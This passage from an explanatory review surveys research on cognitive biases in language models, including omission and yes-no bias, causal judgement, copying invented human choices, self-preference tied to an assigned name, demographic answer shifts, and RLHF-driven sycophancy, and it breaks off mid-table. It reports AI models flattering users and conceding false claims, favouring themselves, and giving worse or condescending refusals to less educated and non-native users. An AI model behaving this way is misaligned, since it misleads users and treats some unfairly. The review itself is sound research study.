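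These figures give only the share of responses that picked an option marked in advance as biased. The study reports no human answers to the same questions, so 17.8% could be more or less than people would score. A model that guesses at random on a question with two options will also choose the biased one half the time, so Qwen2.5-0.5B's 57.3% may reflect incompetence more than any human-like tendency.

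The meaning of the rate also depends on which answers the researchers count as biased. In one example from Knipper and colleagues, you can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so they count choosing the certain 100 as biased. But someone who dislikes risk could choose it without being inconsistent. Bini and colleagues treat the same kind of caution as rational, as long as it doesn't change with the wording.

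Another example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence, but picking the person in the shirt counts as biased, supposedly because both people are equally likely to be the therapist. Models scored badly on this bias, called representativeness, perhaps partly because some of the answers counted as biased are reasonable.

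The comparisons between models are more informative than the rates themselves. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average share of unbiased answers rose from 43% at 0.5 billion parameters to 69% at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion. More detailed prompts reduced some biases and increased others. The share of unbiased answers rose from 72% to 87% for availability, the tendency to judge events by how easily examples come to mind, but fell from 67% to as low as 52% for overattribution, the tendency to blame someone's character for what their situation explains.

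Larger Qwen models were also less biased on the prospect theory questions, whereas larger models in the other study gave fewer rational answers about preferences. This could be because better arithmetic helps with the coin example, where calculating the average payoff gives the answer marked as unbiased, but not with the paired gamble, where both options have the same average payoff.

### Stronger: the preference for doing nothing

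People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 exaggerated this bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their four studies. In the first, 285 people and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

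To test whether models prefer inaction itself or choose it because it is the kinder option, the researchers varied which option required action. For example, someone hates a job that helps many people, and the question is either whether to quit or whether to stay. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both versions. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were. A general preference for altruism would have raised both figures.

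This comparison is stronger than a rate without a baseline because people and models answered the same dilemmas, but it does not show that all models lean towards inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models were each asked 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where pulling it kills one person to save several. GPT-4o advised pulling it in 41.5% of its answers, and the reasoning model o1-mini in 99.2%. When saving the group meant pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o advised it in 0% of its answers and o1-mini in 40.1%. Two models from the same company can therefore differ widely in how readily they recommend action, although the trolley problem is so famous that answers to it may not predict answers to less familiar dilemmas.

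### Absent: many errors about probability

Larger models answered the belief questions more rationally, the reverse of the trend for preferences. The large models that Bini and colleagues tested were 41 points more likely to answer rationally than earlier versions, and 24 points more likely than their smaller counterparts. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

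In every run, all four large models avoided the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Both problems appear in many textbooks, so memory may have helped. But GPT-4 always gave the human-like wrong answer to one of three questions about sample size. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) mentions that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies reported on classic tests. These are the tests that models are most likely to have seen, so new problems are a better check.

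The forecasting task of Bini and colleagues is one such check, because they generated the data themselves. The models saw a chart of 40 values and predicted the next ones. Each value followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, εₜ is a random shock and ρ, the persistence, says how much of each value carries over to the next. At ρ = 0 the latest value is useless for prediction, while at ρ = 1 the series simply moves up or down from wherever it was. People overestimate ρ, so after an unusually high value their forecasts stay too high.

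Bini and colleagues calculated the persistence, ρ, that each model's forecasts implied. For forecasts one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true value. The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated it as people do, especially when the true persistence was low. But the large models also overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. They did the same one step ahead when the researchers told them what kind of rule had generated the series, information that makes no difference to people.

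Kraishan reports that all seven models moved in the opposite direction to people on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of the money or effort already put into it). Because there were just five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-looking answers may have overcorrected them.

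The scoring might also explain the reversals. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and set the sign of their factor k to match. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer but describes k as the benchmark's own, so human-like shifts would come out negative unless Kraishan adjusted k. Anchoring could be an exception if its k comes from the version of the formula that measures distance from the anchor. This is only a suspicion, because Kraishan states that positive scores always mean a shift in the human direction, but the reversals need an independent check.

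Reasoning did not reduce the size of the shifts, measured regardless of direction. Reasoning models scored 0.03 higher on this measure than comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. Knipper and colleagues did find less framing bias with reasoning. QwQ-32B gave unbiased answers 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the similarly sized Qwen2.5-32B. Arithmetic can settle some of their framing questions, such as the choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Kraishan's management scenarios have no such answer, so longer reasoning has less to correct.

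### More rule-bound than people: judging causes

Suppose a car won't start, and the cause could be a flat battery or an empty tank, which are independent problems. You suspect the battery. If you then learn that the tank is empty, you should suspect the battery less, because the empty tank already explains the failure. Psychologists call this explaining away. The causal structure, in which two independent causes share an effect, is called a collider and written C₁ → E ← C₂.

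Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 48 students on eleven judgements about colliders. The stories came from economics, weather and sociology, and each answer was a probability from 0 to 100. Explaining away is the difference

EA = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

or, in the car example, how much more likely a flat battery is when the tank is full than when it is empty. The students scored only about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. The students also let one cause influence their judgement of the other before they knew anything about the effect, as if an empty tank alone made a flat battery more or less likely. Most models did not.

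The stories did not say how often each cause occurs or how reliably it produces the effect, so there was no single correct number. Dettki and colleagues instead fitted a formula to each model's answers, and to the students':

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Subtracting b from the average strength shows how closely a reasoner sticks to the stated causes. Most models scored higher than the students on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1.

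A calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. The table uses invented strengths and assumes that each cause is present half the time.

| Strength m | Background b | Flat battery, if tank full | Flat battery, if tank empty | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Someone who assumes that the two stated causes are the only ones should explain away strongly. Someone who thinks the car could also have a broken starter motor would be right to do so much less. The students' low score may therefore partly reflect sensible assumptions about the world. Such assumptions cannot explain all of it, because the students also believed that the causes affect each other, which contradicts what the experimenters told them. Dettki and colleagues accept that they did not specify in their prompts whether to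 consider unmentioned causes, and that people and models may have filled this gap differently.

Sticking to the stated causes helps in a logic exercise but is risky in medicine or engineering, where the list of causes is rarely complete. This trait also seems fairly recent. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), which used the same human data, GPT-4o and Claude 3 explained away at least partly, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not.

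Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that human biases often work well in practice, and that removing one from a model means choosing what should replace it. For instance, a doctor may describe a treatment positively because it compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording may be responding to information. This is a good reason to judge each bias by its effects. Dentella and colleagues also apply the argument to biases found only in models, but it is much less persuasive there because they do not say what use such a bias would have.

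### No clear human counterpart: the yes-no bias

The clearest candidate for a bias that people lack is the models' tendency to answer "no" to questions about moral dilemmas, whichever way they are worded. Cheung and colleagues asked about the same decision in opposite ways, for example whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to. A consistent adviser who answers "yes" to one should usually answer "no" to the other, but the models too often answered "no" to both. 404 Media reports that in everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

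People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, a bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instead leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral option labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

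In an ordinary yes/no question, the word, its place on the page and the verdict it expresses all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in 1.35 million trials with ten models, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The basic measure compares how often a model endorses a course of action when that requires "yes" ("Do you approve?") and when it requires "no" ("Do you oppose?"):

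contrast = P(endorse, if "yes" endorses) − P(endorse, if "no" endorses)

A consistent model scores 0, and a model that says "no" to everything scores −1. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, and Huang's figures imply about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias towards whichever option came last. When the options were labelled A and B, Huang found almost no preference for either verdict itself, so Sonnet 4.5's answers depended very little on a general reluctance to approve.

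Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on yes/no questions, with a contrast of −0.08. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. This resembles human acquiescence more than the "no" bias of older models. A yes/no question can hide such a preference if the model also tends to avoid the word "yes".

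Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for the affirmative fell from 0.42 to 0.22. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, every effect was small. Huang also let models state their decision in their own words and had another model classify it. Two judge models from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the classifications, and the decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. So most models have a fairly stable position on these dilemmas, which the yes/no format distorts.

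This also matters for earlier comparisons of moral views. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices. But question format affects people too, and Huang did not put all the versions to human participants. Cheung and colleagues established that the swing between opposite wordings was larger in four models than in people. It is still unknown whether people show any of the separate effects in a weaker form.

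### More human-like, or less?

Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences. In the Psych-201 experiments described in the previous section, post-training made models worse at predicting people. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Bini and colleagues compared only post-trained assistants and no base models, so they could not determine what post-training changed. Their conjecture that training on human ratings makes preferences more human-like is still untested.

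The two studies also score models differently. A model that gives the majority's answer in 100 runs out of 100 gets a perfect human-like score from Bini and colleagues, whereas Psych-201 penalises such overconfidence. If post-training makes a model's answers more uniform, the model could become more human-like on one measure and less so on the other without changing its most common answer. Overconfidence did not account for all of the loss of fit, but the studies also differ in their tasks and models. Psych-201 covers far more than the six questions about money and risk that Bini and colleagues used, and their models date from before the loss of fit grew in the Qwen family.

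The moral dilemmas provide a more direct comparison, because Cheung and colleagues tested different versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, did not. Post-training seems to have added an omission bias, which people have in a weaker form, and a yes-no bias, which they barely show. Asking a base model and its post-trained version the preference questions would test whether post-training brings a model closer to people when the choice is about money.

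## How information from the user changes a model's biases

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model only a problem. Users usually also explain their situation, mention their job, paste in an article or carry on from an earlier conversation, and all of this is in the model's context along with the question.

The weights stay the same throughout, but the model computes its probabilities from a different text. For a yes/no question, the quantity to watch is

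p = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

where both probabilities are for the next token. Suppose p is 0.6 for the question alone. With one more sentence about the user, it might be 0.9, 0.55 or still 0.6. The model has no separate step that removes irrelevant sentences first. If it ignores one, that is because training has left its weights responding weakly to such sentences in such questions. A learned tendency can therefore go unnoticed until the context contains something that sets it off.

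### When an answer should change

A model is right to change its answer when the user adds relevant information. If a user writes, "I have lost six kilos in two months. Should I see a doctor?", the weight loss should affect the answer.

| Version | Added sentence | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | None | Asks whether the loss was intentional, or covers both cases |
| Deciding fact | "I haven't changed how I eat or exercise." | Recommends seeing a doctor |
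| Irrelevant fact | "My name is Tyrone." | Same as for the ambiguous version |

A user's name can be relevant to medical advice because it hints at age, sex and ethnicity, and illnesses vary with all three. Experimenters therefore choose questions whose right answer does not depend on these traits. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) had a doctor confirm that the right advice for each symptom was the same whoever was asking. Their salary questions specified the job, city, education and experience, so a name gave no legitimate reason to change the answer.

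Whether a fact about the user is relevant depends on the question. A user's age matters for advice about cancer screening, but not for whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A fact can also affect how a model should explain something without changing what is true. *ELI-Why* (2025) had models explain the same phenomena to readers with elementary, high-school and graduate education. Those explanations should differ in vocabulary and detail but not contradict each other.

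Models can also err by ignoring relevant information. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) reports that two models, EXAONE and Qwen, chose their response language in nearly the same way whether users had limited, working or native command of a second language. EXAONE seemed to pick up rough cues about proficiency from the earlier conversation, but these cues barely affected its choice.

Models often answer a question that lacks a key detail instead of asking for clarification. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed such details from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They mentioned the missing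 detail, or what they had assumed in its place, in only 27 of their 471 answers to the incomplete questions.

### Copying other people's choices

Other people's choices are a harder case than a name because they are sometimes evidence. If the regulars at a restaurant avoid the fish, you have some reason to avoid it too. Psychologists call it social proof when people assume something is good simply because others endorse it.

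In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that the currencies exchange one for one, but that people prefer a smaller number of Tenits to a slightly larger number of Tanas, such as 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The currencies swapped roles in half of the runs. The model then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. At the one-for-one rate, the lottery is always worth 10 units.

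When the sure payment was 10, the models followed the popular currency in 37.5% of runs. This cost them nothing, so it was hardly a mistake. But in 17.0% of runs they also followed it when the sure payment was only 5, giving up half the money.

In a second experiment, the people in the prompt chose the larger amount each time, preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109 and 413 to 407. These choices show only that they didn't value a Tana at more than 413/407 = 1.015 Tenits. They could have valued the two equally or even slightly preferred Tanas. The models still favoured the chosen currency, by a Cohen's d of 0.72. This effect was about as large as in the first experiment, for which Yechiam and Tarabeih give two figures, 0.61 and 0.82. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation described the choices as a preference for that currency.

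The prompt may have contributed to this apparent failure of logic. It included a statement that people treat the currencies differently and introduced the pairs with the word "specifically". A person who took the pairs as examples of that statement might draw the same conclusion. Yechiam and Tarabeih had no human participants, so we can't tell whether people would.

Their third experiment was about loss aversion. The models read about a coin toss that wins $6 on tails and loses between $2 and $7 on heads, along with invented results showing which of these bets people had accepted. They then decided which bets they would accept themselves. From those decisions, Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated a loss-aversion coefficient:

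λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss rejected + 6 / largest loss accepted)

In their example, a model accepts a loss of $4 and rejects a loss of $5. Its coefficient is (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = (1.2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.35, so losses count 1.35 times as much as gains.

| Invented results | Participants | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 10,583 | 1.257 | 1.742 |
| Loss-averse | 43 | 1.218 | 1.742 |
| Gain-seeking | 10,583 | 1.072 | 0.940 |
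| Gain-seeking | 43 | 1.072 | 0.929 |

Because the losses are in whole dollars, the formula can't give exactly 1. Someone who cares only about the average payoff scores 1.10 if they reject the break-even bet at $6 and 0.93 if they accept it. All four scores in the gain-seeking rows are therefore close to neutral, and only the loss-averse results gave either model a clear bias. Qwen seems to have copied the invented participants almost exactly. Most of those participants rejected losses of $4 or more, and someone who accepts a $3 loss but rejects a $4 loss scores 1.75.

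The number of participants made almost no difference. If 60% of 43 people reject a bet, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true figure could be under half. With 10,583 people, the margin is about one point. Ignoring sample size is a mistake that people often make too.

The models read abstracts of real meta-analyses of human loss aversion. One reports a coefficient of 1.96 from 150 studies. Another, which Yechiam co-wrote, reanalyses the same data and finds 1.07. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09 without an abstract, which is neutral on this measure. It was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the second. Qwen's coefficient moved much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. Reading the full papers affected GPT-4o less than reading the abstracts, with coefficients of 1.52 and 1.08.

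The first paper describes loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency, but the model still adopted it. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that studies of bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. However, the prompt also told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". Since that information was mostly about how people behave, some of the effect may have come from following the instruction. Repeating the test without the instruction would be an easy way to check this.

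Two abstracts on the same subject led GPT-4o to different levels of loss aversion. Overload from extra text cannot explain that difference, so what a text says about people seems to matter too. This helps explain why the summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings described in the previous section made models' answers less rational, an effect that Bini and colleagues suggested was due to overload.

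Yechiam and Tarabeih also had GPT-4o decide on all the bets in a single answer, a method that reduces some biases in people. The invented results then changed only its decisions on the break-even bet, where following them did not reduce its expected winnings.

These experiments differ too much from the human research on social proof for their effect sizes to be compared. Asch's participants could see that the group was wrong, whereas the models read a report about strangers and had no perception of their own that it could contradict. It would be easy to give people the same texts and compare their choices with the models' directly.

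### Favouring an assigned identity

The context can also contain information about the model itself. Chatbot companies put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. These usually begin with a line such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI."

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found by accident that a model's preference for itself can depend on the system prompt line that tells it which model it is. On the public websites, they gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 lists of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each word. The models put their own name with good words and the rival's with bad ones 87% to 98% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers reached GPT-4o through its programming interface, which adds no system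 prompt, the figure fell to 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. Without that line, GPT-4o could not reliably identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered Claude 2.0.

This made it possible to assign any identity, including that of a fictional model called Kingo. The table shows how often the models' answers favoured their real name.

| Model and comparison | System prompt gives real name | System prompt gives other name |
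|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT or Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini or GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, GPT or Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini or Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

The models cannot have learned to like Kingo in training, because it does not exist. So the preference followed the name in the context.

The assigned name also affected more practical judgements, though much less. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When it was assigned the name "ChatGPT", it gave a GPT-powered version 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was assigned the name "Gemini", it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Lehr and colleagues ran 24 such comparisons, which also covered job applicants who had praised one of the models and security software built on one of them. The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned name in 20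 of the comparisons. A randomly chosen rating of the matching option was higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option 65.6% of the time.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by adding an instruction to the system prompt to be "neutral and unbiased". In the word task, GPT-4o's preference for its real name over Gemini's fell from 94.3% to 83.5%, and it declined to answer in 65 of 480 runs. Gemini's preference barely changed, from 98.9% to 98.7%. In the six rating experiments they repeated, the matching option's advantage fell from 66.1% to 64.9%.

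Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-play, since a model playing a part should have switched to playing a neutral assistant. They believe that models have a basic association between "me" and "good", which applies to whatever name the context gives them. In support, they report that GPT-4o paired words such as "me" and "myself" with good words almost every time, even with no system prompt.

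The argument isn't conclusive. The "neutral" system prompt still named the model as a company's product, and the word task required it to choose a name for every word and not to answer randomly. In one transcript, GPT-4o's output attributed its choices to "general perceived brand persona". Text in which a product introduces itself is mostly advertising, so a model that has learned how such text continues would also praise Kingo.

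The nearest human counterpart is people's tendency to favour their own group. Psychologists have found this even when an experimenter has just assigned people to the group on trivial grounds, which resembles the Kingo result because neither allegiance has a history. But no experimenter could convince those people that they are someone else. The two effects can be compared in direction but not in size. One effect in the word task has a Cohen's d of 37.5, far larger than effects in psychology, because calculating d involves dividing by the spread of the answers, and GPT-4o's answers hardly varied.

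Models can also favour text they wrote themselves, even when no system prompt identifies them. Because a model's own answers may really be better, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's verdicts with those of three other strong models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to a rival's 52.3% of the time, but the three models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so it was not biased towards itself. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1. Rewriting both sets of answers in one style reduced the bias of Llama 3.1 8B's base model from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Much of this bias may therefore be a preference for a familiar style, which is stored in the model's weights.

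### Who seems to be asking

Users reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. To test whether this affects models' answers, Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics, and added a new question to the end of each. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, on over half of the questions.

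Those changes were statistically significant, but with thousands of conversations even a tiny shift can be significant. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. For the medical and legal topics, Kearney and colleagues also chose the questions each model was least certain about, where a small influence can change the answer.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three other models and measured how large the differences were. Recommended salaries differed by at most $570.65 between user groups, and no more than 2.5 answers out of 50 changed on the other topics. Between individual conversations, however, salaries differed by up to $20,000. The best predictor of the answers was the subject of the earlier conversation, such as travel or looking for a job. Chatting about a holiday should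 not change the salary a model recommends to a software engineer, so the models fail the relevance test badly, but they are not mainly reacting to the user's group.

The way a user's identity is signalled to a model affects its answers more than the identity itself does. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signalled race with a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an explicit note such as "User is a Black male", and calculated how far the signal shifted the answer to each request. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of signal, but at about 0.66 between different kinds of signal for the same group.

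The direction of the bias also depended on the signal. In eight of nine combinations of model and topic, one signal favoured Black users and another favoured White users. An auditor who used only names could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who used only dialect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar pattern for age. On questions about government benefits, the average answers for the youngest and oldest users differed by 0.039 when users stated their age in a message, but by only 0.003 when they gave a name that hinted at it.

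Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit note, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and under 2% from an earlier conversation. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other models' answers. OLMo2-7B was therefore probably responding to the wording itself, but the advice is just as unequal for people who write that way.

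This method comes from audit studies of human employers, in which researchers send out matched job applications that differ only in a feature such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. The designs are similar enough to compare, because the employer or model reads the same text with one detail changed. The outcomes are less comparable, because employers decide whom to interview, whereas these models were advising the applicant. Human audits also have one of the same problems, which is that a name suggests social class as well as race.

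The clearest evidence of worse answers for some users comes from older models. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B scored lower when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, and some imitated broken English. Claude also scored lower for highly educated users from Iran on both of the study's tests.

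Good teachers also adapt their explanations to their audience, but a multiple-choice test has no explanation to simplify, so a lower score means that the user got more wrong answers. A better human parallel, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite, is that native speakers tend to judge people with a foreign accent as less competent and trustworthy. The comparison is loose because the accent studies measured impressions of speakers, while this one measured correct answers. Language models wrote most of the user biographies, and some were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect.

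A stated occupation had a smaller and stranger effect in Sadi and colleagues' experiments. Answers to medical questions averaged 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a patient, and 268 for both a physician and a pharmacology researcher. Most doctors would talk differently to a colleague than to a patient, but the models' answers to physicians and patients were about the same length. The models may have adjusted the content, which the researchers did not score. The experiments also had no control with an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about the weather, so the answers may be longer only because the prompt was longer.

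*Same question, different history* (2026) reports that models credit different inventors depending on the language of the question, though the size of this effect varies widely between models. For example, a class in Lisbon that asks in Portuguese who invented the aeroplane may learn about the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, while a class that asks in English may not. A model can use the language of the question to decide how to write its reply, but the language has no bearing on who flew first. People who went to school in different countries may also name different inventors, but we would expect a bilingual historian to give both classes the same account.

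## Agreement with the user and drift in long conversations

Users often show which answer they would like by giving an opinion or telling a story in which they come off well. A model is sycophantic if its answers follow such hints too closely. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's self-image. For example, a user describes shouting at a flatmate and asks "Was I wrong?", and the reply contains no criticism. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. A model might describe a tax reform in conservative terms to a conservative and in liberal terms to a liberal, without telling either that they are right.

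Both definitions depend on the word "excessive". A user who is right deserves agreement, and one who is upset may deserve sympathy, so a test needs a standard for when agreement is unwarranted. For this reason, *FIGS* (2026), a test with ten-turn conversations, scores warranted sympathy separately from giving in to the user.

### How ratings can reward agreement

When developers train an assistant on human ratings, raters compare two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version,

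P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers without departing too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how strongly the training favours high scores.

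Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, agreeing answers score one point more than corrections, and β is 1. The odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, or a probability of 40%. If corrections score one point more instead, agreement falls to 8%. When agreement scores higher but starts at 1%, it rises only to 2.7%, so the training has little effect when the model already corrects the user almost every time.

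Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who find an AI's reply empathetic also tend to find it sycophantic. Raters may also share the user's mistake, most likely when they wrote the question themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic if users rate the answers to their own questions. Such ratings would also reward perspective sycophancy, because a user who prefers answers written from their own political viewpoint rewards the model for detecting and matching that viewpoint.

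Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

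Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that human raters have only a weak preference for agreement, often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three public collections of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

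That conclusion fits Chatbot Arena poorly. Its largest listed difference, 23.4 points, is for moral claims that the graders had marked as invalid. For the same kind of claim, Community Alignment shows a difference of −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The results may therefore depend a lot on who gives the ratings and what they think they are rating.

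Ratings by a language model can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the criteria penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised each value, and separately on criteria that emphasised its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. This gap is small, even though they had picked values that were likely to produce a difference. With randomly chosen values, training on the value sometimes led to more unwarranted agreement than training on its opposite, and sometimes to less.

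In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and soon withdrew it because the model had become too flattering. This fits the conjecture about users who rate their own conversations, since the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination.

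### From "Are you sure?" to 25 turns

Early tests of agreement with the user were short. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants a question, challenged the answer and recorded whether the assistant changed it. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), the assistants also repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback. The models in those tests are now several generations old.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never concedes and makes a new argument in each turn, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but endorsed the user's claim in turn 12. Tang and colleagues counted a model as having given in only if it asserted the false claim without conditions. The table shows how often models had given in after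 5 and 25 turns, as a percentage of 100 false factual claims and of 100 questions built on a stereotype.

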